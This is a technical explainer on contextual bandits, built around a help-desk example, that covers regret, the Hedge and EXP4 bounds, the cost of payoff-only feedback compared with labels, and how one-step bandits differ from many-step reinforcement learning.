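# Contextual bandits: learning from payoffs, between supervised learning and reinforcement learning

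## The contextual bandit and the terms it uses

A contextual bandit is a learning problem divided into separate rounds. In each round, a learner receives an input, chooses one output from a fixed set, and sees a numerical score for that output. It never sees what the other outputs would have scored, and its choice does not affect later inputs. The best-known examples are choosing which advertisement to put on a web page and which news story to show a visitor. In a 2017 post for Microsoft Research, Agarwal and Langford reported that clicks on the company's MSN news site rose 26 percent when a system of this kind began choosing articles for individual readers.

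*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that some researchers call the contextual bandit "the half-way point" between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. A supervised learner receives the right answer to every training input. In the most general form of reinforcement learning, a learner's outputs change the situations it meets next.

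### Where the name comes from

"One-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine, which has one lever and takes the player's money. In the bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several levers with unknown odds. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to medical trials that kept allocating treatments blindly while one drug was visibly doing better or worse. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, after studying mice in a T-shaped maze, studied people using a "two-armed bandit", a machine whose two levers paid out at random.

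Lattimore and Szepesvári give a small example of the difficulty. After five pulls of each lever, the left one has paid $4 on average and the right one $2, and ten pulls remain. The left lever looks better, but five pulls are little evidence, and the gambler can learn more about the right lever only by pulling it. Exploration means giving outputs that do not currently look best in order to learn their payoffs.

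The "context" in a contextual bandit is information available before each choice, such as a patient's test results or the text of a web page, whereas a slot machine gives the player no information before the pull. According to *From Ads to Interventions*, a survey of the field with an eye to mobile health, Michael Woodroofe wrote the first paper on the problem in 1979, with clinical trials in mind, and Langford and Zhang invented the term. Langford and Zhang wanted to match advertisements to web pages. In their 2007 paper, *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, they did not claim to have coined the term, and they listed two older names for the same problem: bandits with side information, and associative reinforcement learning. The conference lists their paper under the first of these names, as *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information*.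 Statisticians also use the name "bandits with covariates". Because the names vary, a search for "contextual bandits" alone will miss a good deal of the literature.

### One round at the help desk

Suppose a company's help desk uses a tool to answer written enquiries. The tool has K = 10 standard replies and will handle T = 100,000 enquiries. One customer writes, "I changed my phone and now I can't log in." Her message and any attached account details are the **input** (most papers say context). The tool sends reply 3, which explains how to reset a password. This reply is the **output** (action, or arm). Her problem is with the login codes on her old phone, so she rates the reply 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That rating is the **payoff** (reward).

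The tool then updates its estimates, lowering the one for reply 3 on enquiries like this one. It has no direct evidence about reply 1, which explains how to move login codes to a new phone and would have earned 0.9. Each enquiry has ten possible payoffs, so the whole run has a million, of which the tool will observe 100,000.

In symbols, the loop for rounds t = 1, 2, ..., T is:

1. An input $x_t$ arrives.
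2. The learner chooses an output $y_t$ from the K possible ones.
3. The learner sees the payoff $f(x_t, y_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, for that output alone.
4. The learner may change how it will choose in later rounds.

The payoff in step 3 can be random, since two customers with the same problem may rate the same reply differently. Langford and Zhang handle this by drawing the input and all K payoffs together in each round, before the learner chooses. Reply 1 therefore has a definite payoff even though nobody sent it. Regret, defined below, depends on such payoffs.

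What makes the rounds separate is a condition on the inputs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, states it as an equation, which in the notation above becomes

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, y_t) = p(x_{t+1}).$$

In a contextual bandit, neither the last enquiry nor the tool's reply affects the probability of any particular next enquiry. Only the learner's beliefs about payoffs carry over from round to round. A help desk can violate this assumption, because a useless reply may bring the same customer back an hour later with an angrier message.

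Langford and Zhang also assume that every round draws from one fixed distribution. This is separate from the assumption that the tool's choices have no effect on its later inputs. If enquiries about parcels increase each December, the distribution changes, but the tool's replies did not cause the change. Some methods do not need a fixed distribution. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe an extreme version, the adversarial bandit, which requires only that the payoffs lie within known bounds and that whoever sets them does so without knowing the learner's choices.

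If the input never varies, the problem is the same as the gambler's choice among levers, as Janson and Kakade (2023) point out in *Contextual Bandits & a Real-world RL Case Study*. One can therefore treat a contextual bandit with a handful of possible inputs as a collection of ordinary bandits, one for each input. But at the help desk, hardly any two people write the same message, so nearly every one of these bandits would get a single pull. The tool needs rules that cover many inputs, so that it can apply what it learns from one enquiry to similar ones.

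### Policies and regret

A **policy** is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, possibly with some randomness. For example, "If the message mentions a payment, send reply 7; otherwise send reply 5" is a policy. There are far too many policies to consider them all. Even if the staff sorted enquiries into only 50 kinds, there would be 10<sup>50</sup> ways to assign one of the ten replies to each kind. Researchers therefore compare the learner with the best policy in a fixed set, called the **comparison class**. In the help desk example, this class contains N = 1,000 policies.

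Langford and Zhang call the candidate policies hypotheses, and Lattimore and Szepesvári call the class of candidates a competitor class. Lattimore and Szepesvári also use "policy" more broadly, to mean a map from the whole history of choices and payoffs to the next choice, so the learning method itself counts as a policy.

**Regret** is the total payoff of the best policy in the comparison class minus the learner's total payoff. With $\Pi$ for the class and $\pi(x)$ for the output that policy $\pi$ gives to input $x$,

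$$\text{Regret} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, y_t).$$

Theorems usually bound an expected version of this quantity, averaged over the randomness in the inputs, the payoffs and the learner's choices. An example with three rounds and two policies shows how the sum works.

| Round | Enquiry | Tool | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot log in on new phone | reply 3, earns 0.2 | reply 1, earns 0.9 | reply 3, earns 0.2 |
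| 2 | Parcel is late | reply 5, earns 0.7 | reply 5, earns 0.7 | reply 8, earns 0.4 |
| 3 | Card charged twice | reply 2, earns 0.6 | reply 7, earns 0.3 | reply 2, earns 0.6 |

The tool's column adds up to 1.5, policy A's to 1.9 and policy B's to 1.2. Policy A is the best in the class, so the regret is 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4.

The tool did better than policy A in round 3, but regret compares the tool's total payoff with that of a single policy followed throughout. Picking the best entry in each row would give a total of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2, but neither policy does that, so regret isn't measured against 2.2. A learner that beats every policy in the class has negative regret.

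The tool also cannot calculate its own regret from the observed payoffs of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, because the 0.9 in policy A's column belongs to a reply that no customer received. People use regret when they analyse a learning method, or when they simulate it with all the payoffs on file.

The contextual problem differs from the gambler's in that the learner is compared with policies. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) defines the optimum as the best map from contexts to arms, rather than the single best arm as in the older problem. At a help desk, for example, sending everybody the best single reply would be a low standard for comparison.

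Regret normally grows with the number of rounds, T, so the important question is how fast it grows. Lattimore and Szepesvári count a learner as good if its regret divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows. A regret of 1,000 over the 100,000 enquiries would mean an average loss of 0.01 per enquiry compared with the best of the 1,000 policies. The help desk could still perform terribly if all 1,000 policies were terrible. Small regret is a stronger result when the policy class is larger, but it is also harder to achieve.

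### Supervised learning and episodic reinforcement learning

In **supervised learning**, each training input comes with a label, the output that the learner should give. MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2019), a chapter of lecture notes, distinguishes a supervised learner, which is told which output goes with which input, from a reinforcement learner, which has to act and observe a reward. Suppose an experienced staff member marked the right reply to each old enquiry. If the right reply earns 1 and every other reply earns 0, the label "reply 1" gives the payoffs of all ten replies. **Full feedback** reveals what every possible output would have earned. A contextual bandit learner doesn't get full feedback, so it explores to make up for the missing labels.

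**Episodic reinforcement learning** is learning over separate episodes, each a sequence of outputs that can change what the learner sees next within the episode. Suppose the help desk is now a live chat. The tool asks which phone the customer has, and her answer becomes the next input. A different question would have brought a different answer. After five replies the chat closes and a new customer arrives. Nothing in the last chat affects the new one. The number of outputs in one episode is the **horizon**, H, so here H = 5, and T now counts chats. A contextual bandit has H = 1, and Langford and Zhang describe reinforcement learning with a horizon of one as "essentially the same setting". Much of the bandit literature, including *Bandit Algorithms*, instead uses "horizon" to mean the total number of rounds, T.

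### Two meanings of "delayed payoff"

A payoff can be late because the score of one output takes time to arrive. For example, a customer might fill in the help desk's emailed survey three days after getting a reply. At 1,000 enquiries a day, her score arrives after a **delay** of d = 3,000 rounds, and the tool has to answer 3,000 other people without it. Lattimore and Szepesvári mention such delays among the practical nuisances of placing advertisements. The delay slows learning, but the problem still fits the contextual bandit model, because each score belongs to one reply to one enquiry and a record of what the tool sent is enough to match them.

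People also call a payoff delayed when it depends on several outputs and arrives after the last of them. The customer in the live chat gives a single rating of 0.4 to all five replies. We can't tell from the rating whether the third reply spoiled a good conversation or a clever first question rescued a bad one. Agarwal and Langford give the example of Go, where a player makes many moves before the result is known, and the result carries little information about how much any one move contributed. **Credit assignment** is the problem of dividing the result among the moves. The contextual bandit avoids this problem by assuming that an output's payoff contains everything relevant about how good that output was.

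In general, then, a shared payoff does not fit the model, as a robot example in the MIT notes shows. The robot can step left and earn 1, or turn right into a ten-step hallway and earn 1,000 at the far end. A bandit learner that judged each step only by its immediate payoff would find 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so it would always go left. The notes instead use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step as its own payoff plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the best next step. The first trip down the hallway raises the estimate for the last step only, and each further trip raises the estimate one step further back. On the tenth trip, the estimate for turning right reaches 387.4 (1,000 multiplied by 0.9 for each of the nine steps in between) and exceeds the payoff of 1 for the first time.

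The words "in general" allow for one exception. If the tool committed to all five replies before the chat began, the whole script would be a single output and the rating would apply to it alone. The problem would again be a contextual bandit, but with 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 possible outputs instead of 10, and the tool would ignore everything the customer says after her first message.

Some payoffs arrive late and also depend on many earlier actions. Whether a customer renews her contract at the end of the year may depend on every reply she received since January. The help desk can handle the delay by keeping its records until December, but the records will not show how much each reply contributed to the renewal.

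## How learning from payoffs differs from learning from correct answers

Supervised learning will work if the learner knows, after each round, what the other outputs would have earned. Otherwise, the problem calls for bandit methods.

Spam filtering usually has full feedback. The filter has two outputs, inbox and junk, and a user who marks a message as spam reveals the payoff of both. Telling the filter only whether its choice was right or wrong would give it the same information, because ruling out one of two answers leaves the other. But if nobody opens the junk folder, the filter gets no feedback on the messages it put there.

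In news recommendation, the only feedback is the payoff from the story shown. The site records whether a visitor clicks on that story, but this doesn't reveal whether she would have clicked on a different one.

A graded essay gives the student feedback only on the essay they handed in. They learn that it earned 62 out of 100, but not what any other essay would have earned. The teacher's comments may hint at what would have scored better, but they don't include a score for it. A multiple-choice test gives full feedback if the teacher returns the answer key with the score. Without the key, the student sees only the total and can only guess which answers were wrong.

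### How many policies one observation can score

Suppose a staff member labels reply 1 as the correct answer to an enquiry. The tool can then check which reply each of the N = 1,000 policies would have sent and mark every policy right or wrong. If the tool instead has just a customer's rating of 0.2 for reply 3, that rating is evidence only about the policies that would also have sent reply 3.

If the tool picks uniformly at random from the K = 10 replies, it has a 1/K chance of matching the reply any given policy would have sent. We can therefore use each payoff to score 100 of the 1,000 policies on average. Over the run, each policy is scored on about 10,000 enquiries, compared with 100,000 if every enquiry had a label.

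Learning about one of K actions is still far better than learning about one of N policies. The lecture notes *Contextual Bandits* (McMahan and Feldman, 2012) give a search-advertising example with four policies, two of which pick an ad for petunias and two an ad for local florists. The learner follows policy 1, shows the petunia ad, and gets no click. Policy 2 would have shown the same ad, so the better method, described below, counts the failure against both. A learner that treated the four policies as separate levers on a slot machine would count it against policy 1 alone. If the help desk treated its 1,000 policies as separate levers, McMahan and Feldman's regret bound for that approach would be about 37,000, ten times the bound for the better method.

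### Why the learner has to explore

Suppose that after a few weeks the tool settles on reply 3 for every login enquiry. It then gets no more ratings of reply 1 for these enquiries, so if the early ratings were unluckily low, its estimate of reply 1 stays low. A supervised learner can't get stuck in this way, because it receives the correct label whatever it outputs.

In an exercise from the MIT chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, one output earns 1 with probability 0.9 but happens to earn 0 on its first three tries. Another earns 1 with probability 0.1 but earns 1 on its first three tries. Each accident has a probability of one in a thousand, but the bad luck is more dangerous because a learner that underrates an output stops giving it and may never discover the mistake, whereas it would keep giving an overrated output and soon find the error. Learners need exploration to correct mistakes caused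 by underrating.

The data therefore depend on the learner's own behaviour. Two tools that serve identical customers will build up different records if they send different replies, and a tool that never sends reply 1 will learn nothing about it, however long it runs. In active learning, a branch of supervised learning, the learner also influences its data by choosing which inputs to have labelled, but each label is still a correct answer. The bandit learner instead gets a payoff, and its mistakes while learning add to its regret. If the tool sent random replies to 5 percent of enquiries, or 5,000 in all, and each earned on average 0.4 less than the best policy's reply, exploration alone would add 5,000 × 0.4 = 2,000 to its regret.

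### The cost in numbers

Theorists measure the cost of missing feedback by comparing the best guarantees for the two settings. The standard method for full feedback is **Hedge**. It works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the payoff, and it gives policy j the weight

$$w_j = e^{-\eta L_j},$$

where $L_j$ is the policy's total loss so far and η (eta) is a learning rate that the designer chooses. In each round Hedge draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and follows it. The label then reveals every policy's loss, and Hedge updates all the weights.

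A 2006 theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, bounds the expected regret of this method by

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is large when the method learns too slowly, and the second when it overreacts to individual rounds. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). For the help desk, ln N is 6.9 and η is 0.0235, so a policy that is completely wrong on one enquiry loses 2.3 percent of its weight. The regret bound is about 590. Cesa-Bianchi notes in the lecture slides *Online Learning* that for large problems this bound matches the lower bound for any method, including the constants, so it can't be improved. A company that can't predict how many enquiries will come can use a learning rate that shrinks as the rounds go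 by, for which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound of √(T ln N), or about 830.

With payoffs only, the tool can't compute the total losses that Hedge needs. **EXP4** runs the same weighting scheme on estimates of them. Its full name is "Exponential weights algorithm for Exploration and Exploitation with Experts", "experts" being an older word for the candidate policies. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire proposed it in 2002. Each round has four steps:

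1. The tool adds up the weights of the policies that favour each reply. These shares of the total weight are the probabilities with which it sends the ten replies.
2. It sends a reply and observes the payoff.
3. It divides the loss by the probability with which it chose that reply (the **propensity**). The result is its estimated loss for the reply it sent. Its estimate for each of the other nine is 0.
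4. It charges every policy the estimated loss of the reply that the policy would have sent, and updates the weights as Hedge does.

Suppose policies with a quarter of the total weight favour reply 3 for the customer with the new phone, so the tool sends reply 3 with probability 0.25. If it sends that reply, it gets the payoff of 0.2, which is a loss of 0.8. The estimated loss is then 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2. Although no real loss can exceed 1, the estimate is right on average. It is 3.2 in the quarter of cases where the tool sends reply 3 and 0 in the rest, which averages to the actual loss of 0.8.

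The estimates are right on average but they jump about, and this is where K enters. Write $p_y$ for the probability of reply y and $\ell_y$ for its true loss. The square of the estimated loss averages $\ell_y^2/p_y$, which is large for replies that the tool rarely sends. The proof of the regret bound needs these squares weighted by the tool's own probabilities, so the $p_y$ cancels:

$$\sum_{y=1}^{K} p_y \cdot \frac{\ell_y^2}{p_y} = \sum_{y=1}^{K} \ell_y^2 \le K.$$

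With full feedback the tool would use the true losses. The same sum would then be $\sum_y p_y \ell_y^2$, which is at most 1. Missing feedback puts K in the place of that 1, and the regret bound becomes ln N / η + ηKT/2, which is √(2KT ln N) at the best η. This is the proof in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. (The theorem printed above the proof has K and N the wrong way round, which may confuse anyone who looks it up.)

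| | Full feedback (Hedge) | Payoffs only (EXP4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate η | 0.0235 | 0.0037 |
| Bound on regret | √(T ln N / 2) ≈ 590 | √(2KT ln N) ≈ 3,700 |
| Bound per enquiry | 0.006 | 0.037 |

The ratio between the two bounds is 2√K, or about 6.3, but only the √K (about 3.2) comes from the missing feedback. The factor of 2 comes from the proofs. Hedge's proof relies on losses lying between 0 and 1, and an estimated loss such as 3.2 falls outside that range. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses essentially the same algorithm slightly differently and gets a constant that would make the bound about 9,100. Because the bound depends on the proof used, 3,700 is not a forecast.

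The number of policies, N, affects the bound much less than the number of replies does, because N appears only inside a logarithm. If the help desk competed with all 10<sup>50</sup> ways of assigning replies to 50 kinds of enquiry, EXP4's bound would rise only to about 15,000. Computation would be the problem, because EXP4 keeps a separate weight for every policy.

### What a worst-case bound leaves out

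Both bounds hold for any sequence of enquiries and payoffs, including one designed to fool the tool. Ordinary data are often easier, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes the √T rate as pessimistic in many cases. On easy data, regret can stop growing if the tool just follows the policy with the best record so far, but this method has no guarantee on data designed to fool it.

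Agreement among the policies also helps. If all 1,000 would send the same reply to an enquiry, the tool loses nothing by not knowing which policy is best. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound in which a measure of disagreement replaces K. At the help desk this measure would lie between 0, when the policies all agree, and 9. The bound's leading constant of 38e (about 103) is too large to give a useful number for 100,000 enquiries, but the bound explains why a class of similar policies is easier to compete with than a class of very different ones.

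On the worst data, a better method can't improve much on EXP4. According to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the best known general guarantee is of order √(KT ln(N/K)), and no method can guarantee better than order √(KT ln N / ln K). For the help desk, the ln N factor in EXP4's guarantee is 6.9, compared with 4.6 for the corresponding factor in the first expression and 3 in the second.

EXP4's bound is also only an average over the tool's random choices, but a company runs its help desk once. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual bandit algorithms with supervised learning guarantees*, point out that a single run of EXP4 has no comparable guarantee because its estimates have large variance. Their modified version, Exp4.P, keeps regret to order √(KT ln N) with high probability.

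### Turning labels into payoffs

Any labelled dataset can become a bandit problem. For example, if staff have labelled an enquiry "reply 1", a researcher can hide the label and let the tool choose a reply. The tool receives a payoff of 1 if it chose reply 1 and 0 otherwise, then moves on to the next enquiry without seeing the label. This is a convenient way to test bandit methods, because the researcher still has the labels and can calculate the regret.

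Some classification problems already have this form. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that sorts images into more than 10,000 categories while a human rater checks its guesses. The rater only has to say whether a guess is correct, which is much less work than finding the right category.

Converting a classification problem with ten possible replies into a bandit problem loses information. A payoff of 1 identifies the correct reply, but a payoff of 0 rules out only one and leaves nine. If the ten replies are equally likely to be right, a label carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits of information, while the result of one guess carries 0.47 bits on average, about a seventh as much. In *Train Reinforcement Learning Agent for Simple Contextual Bandit Problem*, the software company MathWorks tells its users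 to expect considerably longer training if they recast a classification problem in this way.

A voting scheme shows the loss in terms of mistakes. Suppose one of the 1,000 policies is always right, and the tool sends the reply that gets the most votes from the policies not yet known to have been wrong.

- **With labels**, only the policies that voted for the right reply survive a mistake. They were outvoted or at best tied, so they are at most half of the voters. The tool can halve 1,000 policies only nine times before one is left, so it makes at most 9 mistakes.
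- **With payoffs**, a mistake eliminates only the policies that voted for the reply the tool sent. With ten possible replies, the winner has at least a tenth of the votes, so up to nine tenths of the policies survive. The tool may make as many as 65 mistakes before this argument guarantees that one policy is left.

*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) bounds this ratio for classification in general. When some policy is always right, hiding the labels multiplies the errors by at most 8K log K. When no policy is perfect, the factor is about √K, ignoring logarithms. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) bounds the ratio of mistakes by 6K. In its argument, whenever the tool is wrong and the right label is hidden, it makes K copies of a learner that needs labels and gives each copy a different label. One copy receives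 the right label, and the tool then has to find out which copy's predictions to use.

EXP4 does not use the fact that exactly one reply is correct. Erez and colleagues found a method that does. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order N + √T, which does not depend on K, so for a small class of policies the missing labels add almost no regret in the long run. The method improves on EXP4 only when N is well below √(KT). At the help desk √(KT) is 1,000, so a class of 1,000 policies is too large to benefit.

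For larger classes, Erez and colleagues prove that the √K penalty is unavoidable. In their proof, a default label is right a third of the time on every input, but on one hidden input a special label is right two thirds of the time. The learner can always choose the default and do worse than it could on the hidden input, or it can search for the special label by trying every label on every input. Erez and colleagues choose the number of inputs so that either strategy leads to regret of about √(KT).

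### Why payoffs do not turn back into labels

The tool's record of the customer with the new phone would be the same if reply 6 had been best instead of reply 1, so it is impossible to work out the best reply from that record. The exception is a problem where a payoff of 1 can only mean that the chosen answer is the one correct answer, as in the conversion above.

To get labels, a company has to collect more data, for instance by asking staff to mark the right reply, but it may not need labels. If the old tool varied its replies and recorded its propensities, the company can estimate a policy's average payoff from the log without knowing the right answer to any enquiry.

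A tool trained only on the highly rated log entries, as if each reply sent were the correct one, can learn to send a reply when a better one exists. Suppose a customer with a late parcel rated reply 5 at 0.7 and would have rated reply 9 at 0.95. The tool will learn to send reply 5. It will also tend to copy whatever the old tool sent most often, since those replies had more chances to get a high rating.

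### When the feedback is mixed

Many real problems have a few labels and many payoffs. The labels are very useful at the start. If staff label 2,000 enquiries drawn at random, they can estimate the accuracy of all 1,000 policies to within about 0.05, with 95 percent confidence, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality). To get as many scored cases for each policy from payoffs, the tool would have to send random replies to about 20,000 customers. A sensible plan is to discard the policies that do badly on the labels, start with the ones that do well, and explore among those that remain.

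Labels can mislead the learner when they measure something different from payoffs. Staff might label a reply "right" because it is accurate, even though customers find it useless, or the labels might come from last year's enquiries. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) analyses a case with two outputs in which the learner simply pools its labelled examples with the live payoffs, although they come from different distributions. The learner keeps giving the output that the labels favoured, and its regret can grow exponentially with the number of labelled examples, because more labels make it more confident in the wrong answer. The help desk should therefore check the labels against live ratings on some of the same enquiries, and follow the ratings where they disagree.

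In the other common mixture, an overseer, which can be a person or a system, assigns payoffs by judging outputs. If the overseer scores only the reply that the tool sent, the tool still has a bandit problem. If the overseer scores all ten, the tool has full feedback and can use Hedge or ordinary supervised learning, with no need to explore. This takes ten judgments per enquiry, but because of the K in the regret bound, the tool needs only about a tenth as many enquiries, so the total number of judgments is about the same. The advantage is that the overseer can score a bad reply without anybody sending it to a customer. But the overseer has to guess how customers would have reacted to the nine replies they never received. If the company cares about the customers' own ratings, the overseer's scores give it full feedback only on a substitute for them.

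An overseer can also score only part of the list. Cesa-Bianchi models this by linking two outputs when choosing either one reveals the other's payoff. For the simple bandit without inputs, the K in the regret bound then falls to the size of the largest set of outputs with no links among them. If the ten replies fall into three groups, and scoring one reply reveals the scores of its whole group, K effectively drops from 10 to 3.

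It is best to avoid an arrangement in which the tool learns nothing from the replies it sends and discovers the payoffs only by taking a costly step, such as passing the enquiry to a member of staff. Cesa-Bianchi lists this among the hard problems, where regret grows as T<sup>2/3</sup> instead of √T. For T = 100,000 enquiries, ignoring constants, that is about 2,150 rather than 320. Even a crude rating of every reply is worth collecting if the alternative is an occasional expert answer with no feedback in between.

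## How a one-step problem differs from a many-step one

A learner that sees only the payoff of its own output has to explore. It also has to plan, but only if its outputs change what it sees next or the payoffs available to later outputs. They do in the live chat, but not at a help desk that answers unrelated emails.

The test mentions payoffs separately because an output can change the payoff of a later output without changing the next input. Suppose customers like an apology the first time and resent it the second time. A customer might write the same second message whether or not the tool had already apologised, but apologising again would bring a lower payoff. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Long Horizon Rewards* (2023) treats a mild case, in which each payoff depends on a few earlier inputs and outputs, possibly from long ago. Its methods identify which earlier rounds matter. With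 enough data, regret grows with the square root of the number of those rounds and hardly depends on how far back they are. The company could instead add the tool's earlier replies to the input. The payoff would then depend only on the current input and output, but every reply would change the next input, which makes the problem a many-step one.

### Setting the horizon to one

The usual model of a many-step problem is the **Markov decision process**. An episode starts with an input drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step the learner responds to the input x with an output y, earns f(x, y) on average, and receives a next input x′ with probability P(x′ | x, y). The learner does not know these transition probabilities at the start. The input, called a **state**, has to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

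Write $V_h(x)$ for the most that a learner could earn on average from step h to the end of the episode, starting from x. The value of giving output y at that step is

$$Q_h(x, y) = f(x, y) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, y)\, V_{h+1}(x'),$$

where $V_h(x)$ is the largest $Q_h(x, y)$ over all outputs and $V_{H+1} = 0$, because nothing follows the last step.

Suppose the tool can send two more replies to the customer who can't log in on her new phone. Reply 3 (how to reset a password) earns 0.2 now but annoys her, so the best follow-up earns only 0.1. Asking which phone she has earns nothing now but lets the next reply earn 0.9. Adding the two payoffs gives reply 3 a value of 0.3 and the question a value of 0.9.

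When H = 1, the sum disappears and Q is just f(x, y). The learner has to find a policy π that maximises the average of f(x, π(x)) over the inputs, which is the contextual bandit problem. Zhang, Ji and Du set out this reduction in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020), and Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford note the same special case of their model in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016).

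A bandit learner therefore has no transition probabilities to learn, no credit to divide among steps and no need to plan. A **myopic learner**, which maximises only the current step's payoff, loses nothing by ignoring later steps. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes another difficulty of many-step problems, error amplification: the learner has to allow for its own future mistakes when it decides what to do now. For example, asking about the phone is worth 0.9 only if the tool can use the answer. If the tool's next reply would earn 0.1, reply 3 was the better choice.

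The equation also shows that some problems with several steps are really bandit problems. If the next input has the same distribution whatever the learner does, the sum is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which output is best. For example, a questionnaire with five fixed questions and a rating after each reply can be treated as five bandit rounds. The condition need not hold exactly. If the sum differs by at most 0.01 between any two outputs, a learner that knows the immediate payoffs and ignores the future loses at most 0.01 per step, or 0.05 over a chat of five replies.

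### How quickly matching episodes run out

When a chat of H replies gets one rating at the end, the rating is evidence about a policy only if the policy would have sent all H replies. If the tool picks each reply uniformly at random from K options, it matches a given policy with probability 1/K at each step and 1/K<sup>H</sup> over the whole chat. The table applies this to 100,000 chats with K = 10. The last column gives the worst-case standard error of the average rating over the matching chats.

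| Replies per chat (H) | Possible sequences | Expected matches per policy | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

At H = 5, about 370 of the 1,000 policies would have no matching chat. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes importance sampling, the standard way to score policies from such data. It adds up the ratings of the chats that match a policy, multiplies the total by K<sup>H</sup> and divides by the number of chats. Here K<sup>H</sup> and the number of chats are both 100,000, so the score is just the total of the ratings. A policy with no match scores 0, and a policy with three matches rated 0.8 each scores 2.4, although no chat can earn more than 1. The scores are right on average,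 but their variance is of order K<sup>H</sup>. The method needs on the order of K<sup>H</sup> ln N / ε² chats to find a policy within ε of the best. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is 69 million chats of five replies, compared with 6,900 enquiries that get one reply each.

Rating each reply separately would help with the early steps. Using the second reply's rating requires a match on only the first two replies, which happens in about 1,000 chats. Using the fifth reply's rating would still require a match on all five, which happens in one chat.

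The tool can also follow each of the 1,000 policies for 100 chats and compare the average ratings. By Hoeffding's inequality, all 1,000 averages would then be within 0.23 of the true values with 95 percent probability, however many replies a chat contains. This method uses each chat to evaluate only one policy, which is wasteful when each customer gets one reply, because replying at random would give 10,000 matches per policy and reduce the error to 0.023. For chats of five replies, the method is much better than replying at random. But reducing its error to 0.023 would take 10 million chats, and a class of a million policies would need 1,000 times as many chats as a class of 1,000.

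### A combination lock

Researchers often illustrate the difficulty with a **combination lock**, a problem in which only one sequence of outputs leads to a high payoff. Suppose a customer can recover her account only if the tool sends replies 4, 9, 1, 6 and 2 in that order. The last reply earns 1 and the first four earn 0. Any wrong reply ends the chat and earns 0.1 from the customer for politeness.

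A myopic learner tries all ten replies at the first step. It finds that reply 4 earns 0 and the other nine earn 0.1, so it stops sending reply 4. Over 100,000 chats it earns about 10,000, while the correct sequence would have earned 100,000. Exploring the first step for longer would not help, because it already estimates the immediate payoffs correctly. It would need to maximise the total payoff from each chat instead of the immediate payoff.

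Random replies open the lock once in 100,000 chats on average, and they have a 37 percent chance of never opening it during the run.

Suppose the tool can tell from the customer's messages which stage the recovery has reached. It can record the replies it has tried at each stage and pick an untried one next time, ignoring the 0.1 for now. In the worst case it makes nine mistakes at each of the five stages, or 45 in all, and completes the recovery in the 46th chat. The robot in the hallway also succeeded because it recognised the squares it had visited before.

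The lock is much harder to open if the tool can't detect the stage. Suppose that every chat runs to five replies, the customer answers "OK, done" each time, and the only payoff comes at the end. A failed chat then rules out only one of the 100,000 possible sequences, without showing where the mistake was. Trying the sequences one by one would take 50,000 chats on average.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. They construct problems with only 2H hidden states (ten at the help desk) and a class of K<sup>H</sup> policies. Any method that uses fewer than about K<sup>H</sup>/ε² episodes has at least a one-in-three chance of failing to find a policy within ε of the best. The logarithm of the number of policies is only H ln K, or 11.5 for the help desk. In a contextual bandit, that logarithm, along with K and ε, determines how much data the learner needs,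 so a class of this size would require little data at H = 1.

### When a long horizon costs almost nothing

By contrast, when there are few states and the learner can recognise them, the best guarantees of the late 2010s contained the horizon only in minor terms, although people regarded long problems as very hard. Jiang and Agarwal pointed out this mismatch in *Open Problem* (2018) and suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty. According to Zhang and colleagues, those guarantees were informative only when there were many more episodes than steps per episode.

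Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow in proportion to the horizon. They proposed a lower bound of order SKH/ε², where S is the number of states, while a contextual bandit needs about SK/ε². They assumed that the total payoff of an episode is at most 1. Without some such assumption the comparison would be unfair, because the payoff that can be lost in an episode with 1,000 payoffs of up to 1 each is 1,000 times that in a single round. The help desk meets the assumption if the customer gives one rating per chat.

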